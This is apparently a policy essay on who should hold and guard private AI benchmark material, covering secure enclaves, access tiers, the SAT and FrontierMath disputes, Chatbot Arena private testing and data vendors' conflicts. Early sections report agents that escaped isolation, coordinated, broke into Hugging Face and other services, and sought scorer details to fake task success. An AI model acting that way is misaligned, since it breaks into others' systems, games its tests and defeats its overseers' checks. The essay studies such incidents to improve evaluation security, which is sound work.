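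Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also make cybersecurity tests safer, because if a model tampered with its harness, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. This seems optimistic, because the chip measures software as it loads, and they warn that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the enclave had issued its report. An agent might do the same. Agents also need tools and often a network, which makes it harder to show that nothing can get out.

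An enclave could be of great benefit for ordinary prompts. AVERI's prompts have left the reserve, but if the enclave worked, no developer has a copy. The custodian could reasonably reuse them and should mark such runs separately in the exposure log. However, an enclave protects the material only during a test and does not protect the copy in the custodian's own store.

### When the store is the target

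The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 problems built from real software flaws. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services, but found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. Elastic, a security company, cites a later finding that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets' worth of solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym.

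Early accounts assumed that the agents wanted those solutions. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, describes them as looking for answers that would let them pass. Four weeks later, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, judged that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had begun to exchange messages, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Many were convinced that their own task was impossible, so an honest solution was of little use to them. They hoped that records of other runs would show them how to get a false success accepted.

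This explanation is better founded because it draws on the agents' written reasoning as well as on what they took. But Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one.

If they are right, the scorer's code, old transcripts and unpublished notes on grading need the same protection as the answer key. Publishing the scorer would remove a reason to steal it. The agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and drawn a false conclusion about what the scorer checked, and an accurate description might have prevented some of the trouble. But publishing it would also help the next model cheat. It is better to build scorers that are hard to fool even when the agent knows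 how they work, and to run them where the agent can't reach them.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. Evaluators normally find and remove broken tasks to keep results accurate, but here it would also have been a security measure.

After the attack, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, which refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used an open model on its own machines, which kept the logs and the credentials in them in-house. A custodian that pasted stolen test material into a hosted chatbot to find out what was missing would leak it again.

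### One guarded store or many weaker ones

The agents broke into Hugging Face even though it is a large technology company with its own security staff, which suggests that keeping all test material in one place is risky. Scattering the material has also become less safe. OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into four accounts on four services, according to Forlini. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face failed, and the agents kept trying. A human attacker might overlook a small non-profit's server, but an attacker that can make thousands of attempts with little effort doesn't need to choose between targets.

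The risk of using several smaller stores depends on what each one contains. Suppose ten evaluators each have a 3% chance of a theft in a given year. If each holds a full copy of the same bank, there is a 26% chance that the whole bank gets out. If each holds a different tenth, the chance of losing something is still 26%, but the average loss is only 3% of the material, and a total loss is almost impossible. One central store with the same 3% risk also loses 3% on average, but a theft there exposes the whole bank. Full copies are the worst of the three options, and a custodian creates them when it sends its bank to every evaluator who asks.

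A central store will also attract more attacks. If it faces ten serious attempts a year where a small store faces one, each attempt has to be ten times less likely to succeed to keep the yearly risk at 3%. That may be achievable, because one custodian could afford monitoring that ten small evaluators probably could not. Hugging Face, for example, changed its alerts after the agents moved through its systems over a weekend, and a serious alert now reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

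On balance, one guarded store seems better for material in regular use, as long as evaluators run their tests inside it or in enclaves and don't take copies away. The reserve set should be kept elsewhere, on different systems and under a different organisation's control. It is needed most just after a theft from the main store, when the custodian has to find out which models have benefited from the stolen material.

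A thief can also alter the test material. A changed answer key would make every evaluator's results wrong in the same way, and their agreement would make the error harder to spot. The custodian can guard against this with little effort by publishing a hash of every file when it issues a version. Evaluators can then check that they are running the tasks and scorer the custodian released, and the hashes reveal nothing useful about the contents.

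## Who may see, use and check the assets

Evaluators can use a published hash to confirm that they have the custodian's files, but not to check whether the answers in those files are right. Somebody has to read the tasks to check the answers, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. The custodian can ease this conflict by granting four kinds of access separately: reading the content, running it on a model without reading it, seeing the results, and inspecting the quality, which means checking tasks and scorers for faults and publishing the findings.

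Suppose a custodian keeps a secret bank of 500 coding tasks on its own machines. It could divide the permissions like this:

| Party | Read | Run | See results | Inspect quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved evaluator | No | Yes, on the custodian's machines | Scores from its own runs | No |
| Developer | No | No | Its own model's scores | Only through an appeal |
| Inspector | A random sample | Yes | Every model's scores | Yes |
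| Public | Retired tasks | Retired tasks | Overall scores | Retired tasks |

The evaluator gets a score without seeing the questions, and a double-blind evaluation can make this possible even when a developer won't hand over its model. However, the evaluator can't read the transcripts because they contain the prompts, so the custodian has to look for cheating on the evaluator's behalf.

### The argument for private content and public design

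In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a general rule that a benchmark's content should be hidden and its design published. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key, and the formula that combines the results into one score. The design is the ability the test should measure and the evidence that the test measures it.

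They start their argument with contamination, citing a check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones.

They then use economic theory to treat testing as a game. The custodian first sets the test, and the developer then chooses how to spend its effort. One result they borrow, from Ederer, Holden and Meyer, concerns a tester who announces two possible sets of weights and picks one at random. Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between coding and biology. If it knows that coding counts for 80% of the score, it will put everything into coding and earn 8 points. If coding and biology are equally likely to count for 80%, putting everything into coding earns 8 or 2 points, while an even split always earns 5. Both choices average 5, so a developer that dislikes risk will work on both subjects.

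That last condition is doubtful for AI developers. If most of the reward goes to whoever tops a leaderboard, a developer may prefer to gamble. Truong and colleagues also concede in an appendix that secrecy can backfire. Developers could pool their scores to work out what is in a fixed hidden test, and some models predict less accurate results when the tester doesn't know what the developers believe about the test. Preventing contamination is the stronger reason for hiding questions.

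A public design helps users judge whether to trust a test. Without one, they can't tell whether a supposed test of general intelligence mostly measures coding, or whether a company that sells services to developers has shaped its test to suit those customers.

The scorer fits this division badly, because Truong and colleagues count the matching rule and the combining formula as content but elsewhere list scoring criteria among the things to publish. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, publishes the weights in its index and marks which component tests are private. In September 2026 it gave more weight to private test sets "to prevent gaming". Publishing the formula seems right, because readers can't interpret a total score without knowing what went into it.

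### What the SAT and the face recognition tests show

Truong and colleagues support the rule with case studies, and NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test is one of the two closest to their ideal. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images that it often keeps secret even after the test. It publishes its protocols and error rates, including differences between demographic groups. This protects the images well because companies hand their software over to NIST, which they rarely do with commercial AI models. Truong and colleagues rate NIST's design as only moderately public, so some of the trust in its results must come from its position as a government body with nothing to sell.

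The other is the SAT, an American university admissions test owned by the College Board. The College Board keeps questions confidential while they are in use, and publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. But a New York law has required disclosure of used admissions tests since January 1980, and Education Week (1981) reported that California had passed a similar law covering half of the tests given each year.

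Two errors on the SAT soon became public, within a week of each other in March 1981. Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT*, a page on a personal website, attributes both discoveries directly to the New York law. To correct one error, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the SAT, raised 20,000 of 87,000 scores in New York by an average of 10 points. Between 40 and 50 more students then received state scholarships.

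A 1982 SAT question asked how many turns a small circle makes as it rolls around one with three times its circumference. The official answer was three, but the correct answer is four, because travelling around the large circle adds a turn. Four was not among the options. Education Week reported the College Board's explanation in *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982). Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers concluded in ETS's own study, *Was There One Distractor Too Many?* (1983), that the question could be considered ambiguous because it didn't specify a frame of reference.

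At the time, ETS tried out every new question on students and then had two or three staff members review the assembled test, according to David Owen, who obtained a set of its confidential reviews through a court case. A trial on students would probably not expose the flaw in the circle question, since strong students tend to choose the answer the author intended. Disclosure was still revealing faults in 2019, when Compass Prep, a tutoring company, described a released SAT whose answer key had at first accepted only whole numbers and marked 12.5 wrong.

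The SAT is therefore a precedent for keeping questions secret until use and publishing them afterwards. Publishing only the test's design would not have revealed these errors, because the circle question presumably matched its specification. The same is true of AI tests. A description of SWE-bench Verified would not have shown that the pylint task required a function name missing from the prompt. FrontierMath's problems were mostly private, and its errors remained until Epoch AI had the problems reviewed again.

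### Checking tasks that most people can't read

The simplest remedy is to release retired tasks. If a custodian publishes 50 and outsiders find ten broken, the best estimate is that 20% of the bank is broken, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 34%. But the retired tasks may not resemble the rest, because custodians retire tasks that have leaked or become too easy. Releasing a few randomly chosen live tasks each year would give a less biased estimate. Neither method finds an error before it has affected some results, and a custodian can't release anchor tasks that are still in use.

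Inspectors sworn to confidentiality could read live tasks, find errors sooner and publish the share of tasks they found faulty. The usefulness of their inspections would depend on the terms they worked under. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms of the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The investigators had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Inspectors of a task bank should draw their own random sample, run the scorer themselves and publish the defect rate without approval. The custodian needs only the right to remove the tasks' contents from the report.

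If 5% of the tasks in a bank are faulty, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty task, though the inspector still has to recognise it.

Outsiders can do some checking without reading the tasks. Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries can sometimes make up for limited access to a model, for example when measuring unfairness, but that access was decisive for detecting a developer that misreports its model's answers. The same is probably true of test material. For example, a custodian could publish every model's result on every numbered task, and outsiders could look for tasks that weak models pass and strong ones fail.

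Researchers at MIT and IBM did this kind of analysis with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In both votes, the leading model had lost to one ranked below 40th. Statistics were enough to find the two votes, but the judgment that most people would have voted differently came from another AI model that reviewed them.

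Cryptographic fingerprints solve a narrower problem by letting anyone check that the retired tasks a custodian releases are the ones it used, with no undisclosed changes. The custodian can also prove this for one task at a time. With 1,024 tasks, it hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, which it publishes. To prove that a particular task was in the bank, it reveals that task and ten of the other hashes, while the other 1,023 tasks stay secret. Short files need random characters added before hashing. Otherwise, if an answer file held only a whole number below 1,000, anyone could hash all thousand possibilities and find the match.

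### Unequal access on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows what can happen when some developers have better access than others. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using a formula like the Rasch model's, but with the opponent's score in place of the task's difficulty.

A developer could test several private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena under false names, withdraw the weaker ones and publish the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had 27 such variants on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had ten, and no university laboratory had any.

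This raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest of several noisy results is usually a lucky one. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected gain is about 1.5 standard deviations for ten variants, 1.9 for 20, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. The gain therefore depends mainly on how widely the scores vary. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points for ten variants and about 50 for 20. These can't both come from the same distribution, because more variants should give a larger gain.

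LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary variance. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain fades to zero as new votes come in. Eleven points implies a standard deviation of about five, close to the random error expected from 3,000 votes, so LMArena's estimate is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone.

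Real variants also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, a gap that chance easily explains. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them, and chance is a less plausible explanation for that gap. New votes won't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between variants. LMArena considers this a benefit because, in its view, a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the variant that Arena's voters like best may not be the best at anything else, or even the one released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference.

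Private testing also gives developers more data, because each extra variant collects more of the visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Singh and colleagues also put open models' share of the site at 8.8%, while LMArena puts it at 40.9%, mostly because they define "open" differently. Singh and colleagues count 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for open-weight models, which together come close to LMArena's figure.

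Both sides have commercial interests. Several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the site, and LMArena (2026) says it earns its revenue from paid evaluations for AI laboratories and other companies.

The operators have since adopted some of the paper's recommendations. In a September policy, LMArena (2025) promised a public list of retired models. Under the same policy, it marks the score of any model tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required developers who wanted a score listed before public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models were identical. Publicly available models now usually have an equal chance of appearing.

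Singh and colleagues' two recommendations aimed most directly at private testing were a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time, and permanent publication of every score. Arena has adopted neither. It still lets developers withdraw unreleased models, reports those results to them privately, and gives them conversation data from the tests. A simple compromise would be to publish the number of variants tested beside each score, so that readers could discount a result that was the best of 27.

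### Answers that are dangerous to publish

A biology or cybersecurity task may need to stay secret for safety rather than fair scoring, because its answer key could explain how to grow a pathogen or break into a system. The most direct guidance on this is *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI Safety Institute. It recommends openness by default, including for scoring code and judges' instructions, with three exceptions: datasets that contain hazardous information, methods for breaking a model's safeguards, and test sets that could contaminate training data.

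For a hazardous dataset, ISED proposes that evaluators publish how they built and validated it, a general description of its contents and perhaps some invented examples. Vetted recipients with a legitimate need could see more. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks, and developers.

Who should be kept from seeing an asset, and for how long, depends on why it is secret. To prevent contamination, the custodian has to keep tasks from developers above all. But when an evaluator finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer needs the details more than anyone, because only the developer can repair the model. An ordinary task can become public once it is retired, but instructions for making a weapon are just as dangerous after every model has learned to give them. A cybersecurity answer falls between the two, because it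 loses much of its value to attackers once most users have fixed the flaw.

Custodians of hazardous task banks therefore can't rely on releasing old tasks to expose errors. They need sworn inspectors, and few people have both the expertise to check a virology answer and the clearance to read it. Custodians should recruit these inspectors from outside the group that wrote the tasks, even if this takes longer.

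To limit contamination, ISED advises evaluators to keep a large share of each test set private, because developers can generate similar training examples from whatever is public. It does not specify the exact share.

### A gate in operation

*Agents Last Exam*, a benchmark from the Berkeley RDI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, tests AI agents on tasks such as completing tax forms. Anyone can download the prompts and input files, but access to the reference answers used for scoring is restricted on Hugging Face.

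Applicants log in, fill in a form and accept the terms, and a person then decides on each request. Approved users may not train models on the answers, pass them on, or let an agent see them during a test. The system records each user's name, email address, time of access and form responses. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose access and their place on the leaderboard.

Because the prompts are public and the answers are gated, outsiders can spot an unclear prompt without permission, and approved users can check the answers too. However, exclusion from the leaderboard deters hardly anyone except developers that want to be on it. A developer could also pay people to solve the public prompts and train on their solutions without touching the gated files. And an evaluator needs the answers to score its own runs, so anyone allowed to run the full test can also read them.

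A scoring service would let an evaluator use the answer key without seeing it. The evaluator would upload the agent's output and get back a score. The custodian would have to limit the number of attempts, because someone with unlimited guesses can eventually reconstruct the key.

### Small evaluators, foreign institutes and appeals

If a custodian requires evaluators to have a secure building and a legal department, only governments and large firms will qualify. That would exclude small evaluators, which often have more freedom to criticise. Goyal and colleagues describe a similar choice in auditing, between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many independent ones with limited access. Letting evaluators run tasks on the custodian's machines suits the larger, independent group, because it exposes little and requires no special premises. The custodian should publish its access criteria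 and decide on each request within a fixed number of days, because evaluators get so little time with a new model.

Foreign institutes in the international network fit ISED's category of trusted bodies and could receive hazardous material under agreed controls. An institute outside the network could still run the tests, but it would have little reason to trust a score from another government's secret questions. The custodian should therefore let it nominate someone to inspect at least the non-hazardous parts. Some institutes will also need to read tasks to translate them. The custodian can give them a separate portion of the bank, so that a leak in one country doesn't spoil the test everywhere.

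A developer that disputes its score is in the hardest position, because it can't point to a fault in a task it has never read, and showing it the task would make the task unusable for later tests. A reasonable procedure would let the developer object by a deadline, based on its scores and what it knows about its model's behaviour. The custodian would first use the published fingerprint to prove that it had run the right version. Independent experts would then read the disputed tasks.

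The experts should also review some tasks that the model passed, without knowing which tasks it passed and which it failed. Suppose a model scores 60 out of 100, and the scorer has wrongly failed it on five tasks and wrongly passed it on five others. The errors cancel out, so 60 is the right score. If the experts review only the failures, as the developer would prefer, they will correct only the five wrongful failures and raise the score to 65.

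If a task turns out to be faulty, the custodian should rescore every model that took it, as ETS rescored all 300,000 tests in 1982, and publish the decision. Otherwise the developers with the most staff to write appeals would gradually get the best scores. The custodian should take particular care with results near a threshold. An average correction of 10 points made no practical difference to most of the New York students, but it decided whether a few dozen of them got a scholarship. A similar correction could decide whether a developer may release a model.

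## Who should hold the assets

A custodian that decides appeals can change a score that a product's release depends on, so it matters who pays the custodian and who could put pressure on it. Government institutes, consortia, non-profits, data companies and developers already keep test material. They could also form a federation, in which each evaluator keeps its own tasks and shares only calibration artifacts.

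### Writing a test and keeping it

Published advice mostly concerns who should write tests. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compare four arrangements. A government institute can write a test alone, write it with paid experts, fund outsiders to write it independently, or leave the work to AI companies. Their nine criteria include the expertise the risk and method require, the need for classified information, urgency, access to models, cost, and how easily others could verify that the test works.

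They apply the criteria in two steps. They first ask who has the skills, clearance, access and money to write the test. Of those who do, they then ask who would be quickest and who is independent enough for the severity of the risk. If a capable writer has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body would notice if the finished test didn't work.

A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon may need classified information and deep access to the model, so Thurnherr and colleagues would leave it to government. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task. For one that used only unclassified biology, they would instead fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require companies to write tests that others can verify.

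Choosing a custodian takes the same two steps as choosing an author, but the criteria carry different weights. Access to a model matters less, because a custodian can store tasks without it, while an author may need it to tune the test. Speed matters most when nobody has a test yet, whereas a custodian has to maintain the exposure log for years. Adding holders of the same tasks leads to more leaks, without the variety that additional authors bring. Independence matters more in a custodian, because one that secretly shows tasks to a developer may leave no trace, whereas outsiders can check an author's finished test by running it. A company that shouldn't keep a test may therefore still be the best one to write it.

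These are rough ratings of the candidates as custodians:

| Candidate | Independence from developers | Security clearance | Technical skill | Stable funding | Speed of renewal | Acceptance abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | High | High | High | Medium | Low | Low outside allies |
| Industry consortium | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Non-profit | Depends on funders | Low | High | Low | High | Medium |
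| Commercial curator | Low | Medium | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Developer | None | Medium | High | High | High | Low |
| Federation | Varies | High for some members | Uneven | Medium | Medium | High |

Technical skill hardly separates them, since all of them already run demanding tests.

### Government institutes

A government institute can hold classified material and has nothing to sell to developers. AISI already keeps cyber ranges such as The Last Ones, and CAISI keeps its own non-public version of CVE-Bench. But Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating the need for clearance. Much biological testing only measures whether a model gives useful guidance on laboratory methods, and people can write those tests without state secrets. The need for clearance is a good reason for governments to keep the most hazardous tasks, but not the other assets.

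The main objection is that governments change their minds. In June 2025, months after Scale AI announced its partnership with the US AI Safety Institute, the government renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a new remit. A reorganisation needn't damage the tests, but a custodian has to keep its records intact through many reorganisations. Thurnherr and colleagues also fear that budget cuts could turn an institute into a "single point of failure" if nobody else can do its work.

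Acceptance abroad is harder to get. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, using some private benchmarks. CAISI found that the models were behind American ones in both performance and security. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American AI exports, so a Chinese reader could reasonably ask for evidence. The result may well be right, but a foreign government would need to inspect the tasks to verify it.

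### Consortia and non-profits

MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, has competing companies among its members. If it favoured Google's models, Microsoft would have reason to complain. A consortium is therefore well protected against favouring one member, but less so against being lenient to all of them, because every developer among its members gains if the test leaves out the harmful answers that models give most often. MLCommons could reduce this risk by giving outsiders the final say on what the test covers and when to retire a prompt.

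Small non-profits renew their tests faster. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3, an entirely different kind of test, a year later. Non-profits can also refuse developers' money, but then they have to raise it elsewhere. METR relies mainly on donations, and it has timed humans on only five of its 31 longest tasks. Epoch AI accepted a developer's money for FrontierMath, and the dispute that followed shows in unusual detail what can go wrong.

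### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict precautions, such as not discussing the problems by email. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of them believed only Epoch would use their work. In fact OpenAI had commissioned it, and the public learned this in stages:

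| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The benchmark, with no mention of OpenAI |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI's "support", in a revised paper, on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's access to most problems and solutions, after a complaint on the forum LessWrong |
| Later in January 2025 | OpenAI's ownership of the 300 commissioned problems |

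Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data, and he called it a mistake not to have pushed harder for openness. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives a slightly different account. It says Epoch could tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work but needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. The two accounts are compatible if Epoch could mention a company without naming it. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that a company was sponsoring the work, but not systematically.

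The accounts of the holdout set, the problems reserved for independent checking, are harder to reconcile. Besiroglu described a set that OpenAI had never seen. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. Epoch later said that OpenAI would receive the 50 problems without their solutions. When OpenAI announced that o3 had scored over 25%, Epoch therefore had no finished holdout set to check the claim against.

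Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. Besiroglu said OpenAI had promised verbally not to, an OpenAI employee denied that the data had guided o3's development, and Glazer personally thought the score was legitimate. But *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Epoch could not reproduce the score, and that as late as September 2025 the best result in Epoch's own tests was GPT-5's 24.83%. The gap is weak evidence of misuse, because a different harness, computing budget or version of o3 could also explain it.

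Critics on the forum pointed out that a promise not to train on the problems wouldn't cover the most valuable use of them. A developer that can run the test as often as it likes can try many small models and keep whichever design scores best, without training on any of the problems. Rivals without the problems can't do this. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, since outsiders couldn't verify it, but another replied that breaking one would at least carry legal risk.

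By 2026, besides the 20 Tier 4 problems, Epoch AI was also withholding the solutions to 53 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 withheld ones. With only 53 problems withheld, a gap of less than about 15 points could easily be chance, so this check could miss a substantial advantage from having the solutions.

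On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 problems shared with OpenAI and ten of the 20 held-out ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* correctly describes this as "no evidence of over-fitting", but the result doesn't rule over-fitting out. If the two groups were equally hard, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems were probably easier, or contained fewer errors, and this could hide an advantage on the shared ones. Epoch could check whether models from other developers show the same gap. A similar gap would mean that the held-out problems are easier, while a much wider one could mean that OpenAI's models are benefiting from access to the shared problems.

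Google and OpenAI had unequal access to Epoch's problems, even though Epoch tested Google's system carefully. Epoch's staff entered the Tier 4 problems into Google's mathematics system, described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), and collected the answers themselves. Google's team saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of 48. OpenAI had 28 of the same problems with their solutions.

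Ownership also limited what Epoch could do as custodian. Epoch could test any model on FrontierMath and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to give the questions to another evaluator. Without that permission, other evaluators could cite FrontierMath but couldn't run it themselves.

The terms for Epoch's next test are better. Epoch alone owns *Open Problems*, its set of unsolved mathematical questions, and sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* commits Epoch to granting this access uniformly and never exclusively. But Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026. This income therefore still comes from one developer, though OpenAI no longer owns the problems or controls who else may use them.

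Unsolved questions also need less guarding because there is no answer key to protect, so the custodian's independence matters less than it does for an ordinary task bank. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, for example, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had proved as of August 2026. Once somebody proves one, Epoch can leave it out when comparing models trained after the proof.

One commenter on the forum used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the original FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which is what a non-profit would have needed to build it without a sponsor. The estimate is a guess, but a government or a large foundation could afford even the upper figure.

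### Companies that sell training data

Some companies write test questions and also sell training data to the developers they test. Scale AI is the usual example. It keeps private test sets, hires experts to judge the answers, and publishes rankings called the SEAL leaderboards. The strongest argument for making it a custodian is that it already employs the writers and reviewers and can quickly replace tasks that are no longer useful. It also earns money from that work, so it doesn't have to raise a new grant every year.

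In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) explain how this business could distort the rankings. A company might act in bad faith by choosing subjects in which a paying client's model is strong. Even without bad faith, its test questions might resemble the training questions it has sold, and people who write training answers and later judge the test may prefer a model that has learned their style.

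They simulated the problem of shared annotators with language models in place of people. GPT-4o played the annotators of one company and Claude 3.5 Sonnet those of another, chosen because the two had nearly equal scores on Chatbot Arena. Each answered the same 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies then responded to 805 new questions, and the two "companies" judged the results:

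| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

When the results are converted to the kind of rating that Chatbot Arena used, the gap between the models is 7 points with GPT-4o as the judge. With Claude as the judge it is 81 points, much larger than some leads that developers boast about.

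The experiment shows that the choice of judge can change the ranking, but it doesn't show which judge was biased. Perhaps the model trained on Claude's answers was better and GPT-4o underrated it, or perhaps the two models were equal and Claude favoured its own style. Human verdicts on the same answers would have helped to settle this. The effect is probably smaller in a real company, because hundreds of annotators write less uniformly than one model. Bansal and Maini say they don't see this effect in Scale's actual rankings. Maini worked for DatologyAI, another training data company.

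Bansal and Maini pointed out that Scale ranked OpenAI and Cohere while both were its customers. The financial conflict became more serious in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of Scale and Scale's chief executive left to lead Meta's AI work. A company that is nearly half owned by one developer can't be a neutral custodian of tests for that developer's competitors, even if its questions are good.

Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a statement of their financial ties, and that companies separate the staff who sell data from those who test models, as banks separate their trading and advisory divisions. Disclosure would help readers interpret a ranking, but wouldn't stop a leak. It would be better to buy questions from several companies and hand them to a separate custodian, as MLCommons did with its first prompts. Each seller would still know the questions it sold, so the custodian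 should add some from other sources and check whether a seller's clients do unusually well on the questions that seller supplied.

### Developers

Developers know their models best and can afford more reviewers than any non-profit. A small custodian would have struggled to pay for OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks, which put five or more engineers on each disputed task. Developers also have a reason to keep good tests, because their own decisions depend on accurate ones.

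The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' trade association, says that outside assessments complement internal ones without replacing them, and are particularly helpful in classified or highly specialised fields where a developer may lack data or expertise. It admits that evaluators' results are hard to compare because AI evaluation has no technical standards.

Letting developers hold the assets is a problem when a result is close, such as when a developer reports that its model falls just below a dangerous level of skill. The Forum recommends having an outsider repeat such tests, which requires the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical model. But it concedes that this may be infeasible if the procedure would reveal company secrets. The developer would then be deciding whether anyone could check its own result.

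Developers could keep writing and running their own tests, but deposit a sealed copy of each one, with its scorer and harness, at an outside custodian before running it for a release decision. The custodian could later confirm that nobody had changed the test after seeing the score. If the result was close, an approved evaluator could rerun the test. Developers would object to the risk of a leak, but a theft of the deposit would expose only the test, not the model.

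### Biological standards and computer viruses

Medicine has relied on a shared custodian for decades. Two batches of a vaccine or hormone can weigh the same but differ in strength, so laboratories compare each batch with a reference preparation of agreed strength. The World Health Organization sets these standards, and a British institute at South Mimms makes and distributes more than 90% of them.

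The standard for COVID-19 antibodies shows the steps. The institute pooled blood plasma from recovered patients, divided it into identical glass ampoules and sent samples to 44 laboratories in 15 countries, which measured them by their own methods. In December 2020 a WHO expert committee reviewed the results, adopted the preparation and set its strength at 250 units per ampoule. The number was arbitrary, but it let laboratories report results in the same unit. Demand exhausted the stock, and in 2022 the WHO adopted a replacement whose strength other laboratories had measured against the original.

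Britain stores the material, but laboratories in other countries help measure its value and a WHO committee approves the number. This is why a French or Japanese laboratory can accept a standard it doesn't control. An AI custodian could copy the arrangement. For example, AISI might store a reference model while institutes in several countries measure its pass rate and the international network approves the figure. Countries can withdraw their backing, as the United States did when it left the WHO in January 2026.

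The comparison works for reference models and labelled transcripts, which a custodian can send out openly, but not for secret tasks. An evaluator who leaks one task spoils every copy of it, because access to the answer raises a model's score. Ampoules don't have this problem, since a laboratory can open one and leave the others intact, and knowing its strength doesn't make the next vaccine stronger.

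The WildList is a less encouraging precedent. In 1993 the antivirus researcher Joe Wells began a list of computer viruses known to be spreading among ordinary users. The main list included only viruses reported by at least two of his volunteers, most of whom worked for antivirus companies. Testers had been using their own collections, which often included viruses that had never infected anyone, so a common list made results much easier to compare. The magazine Virus Bulletin gave its VB100 award to products that detected every virus on the list and raised no false alarms on clean files.

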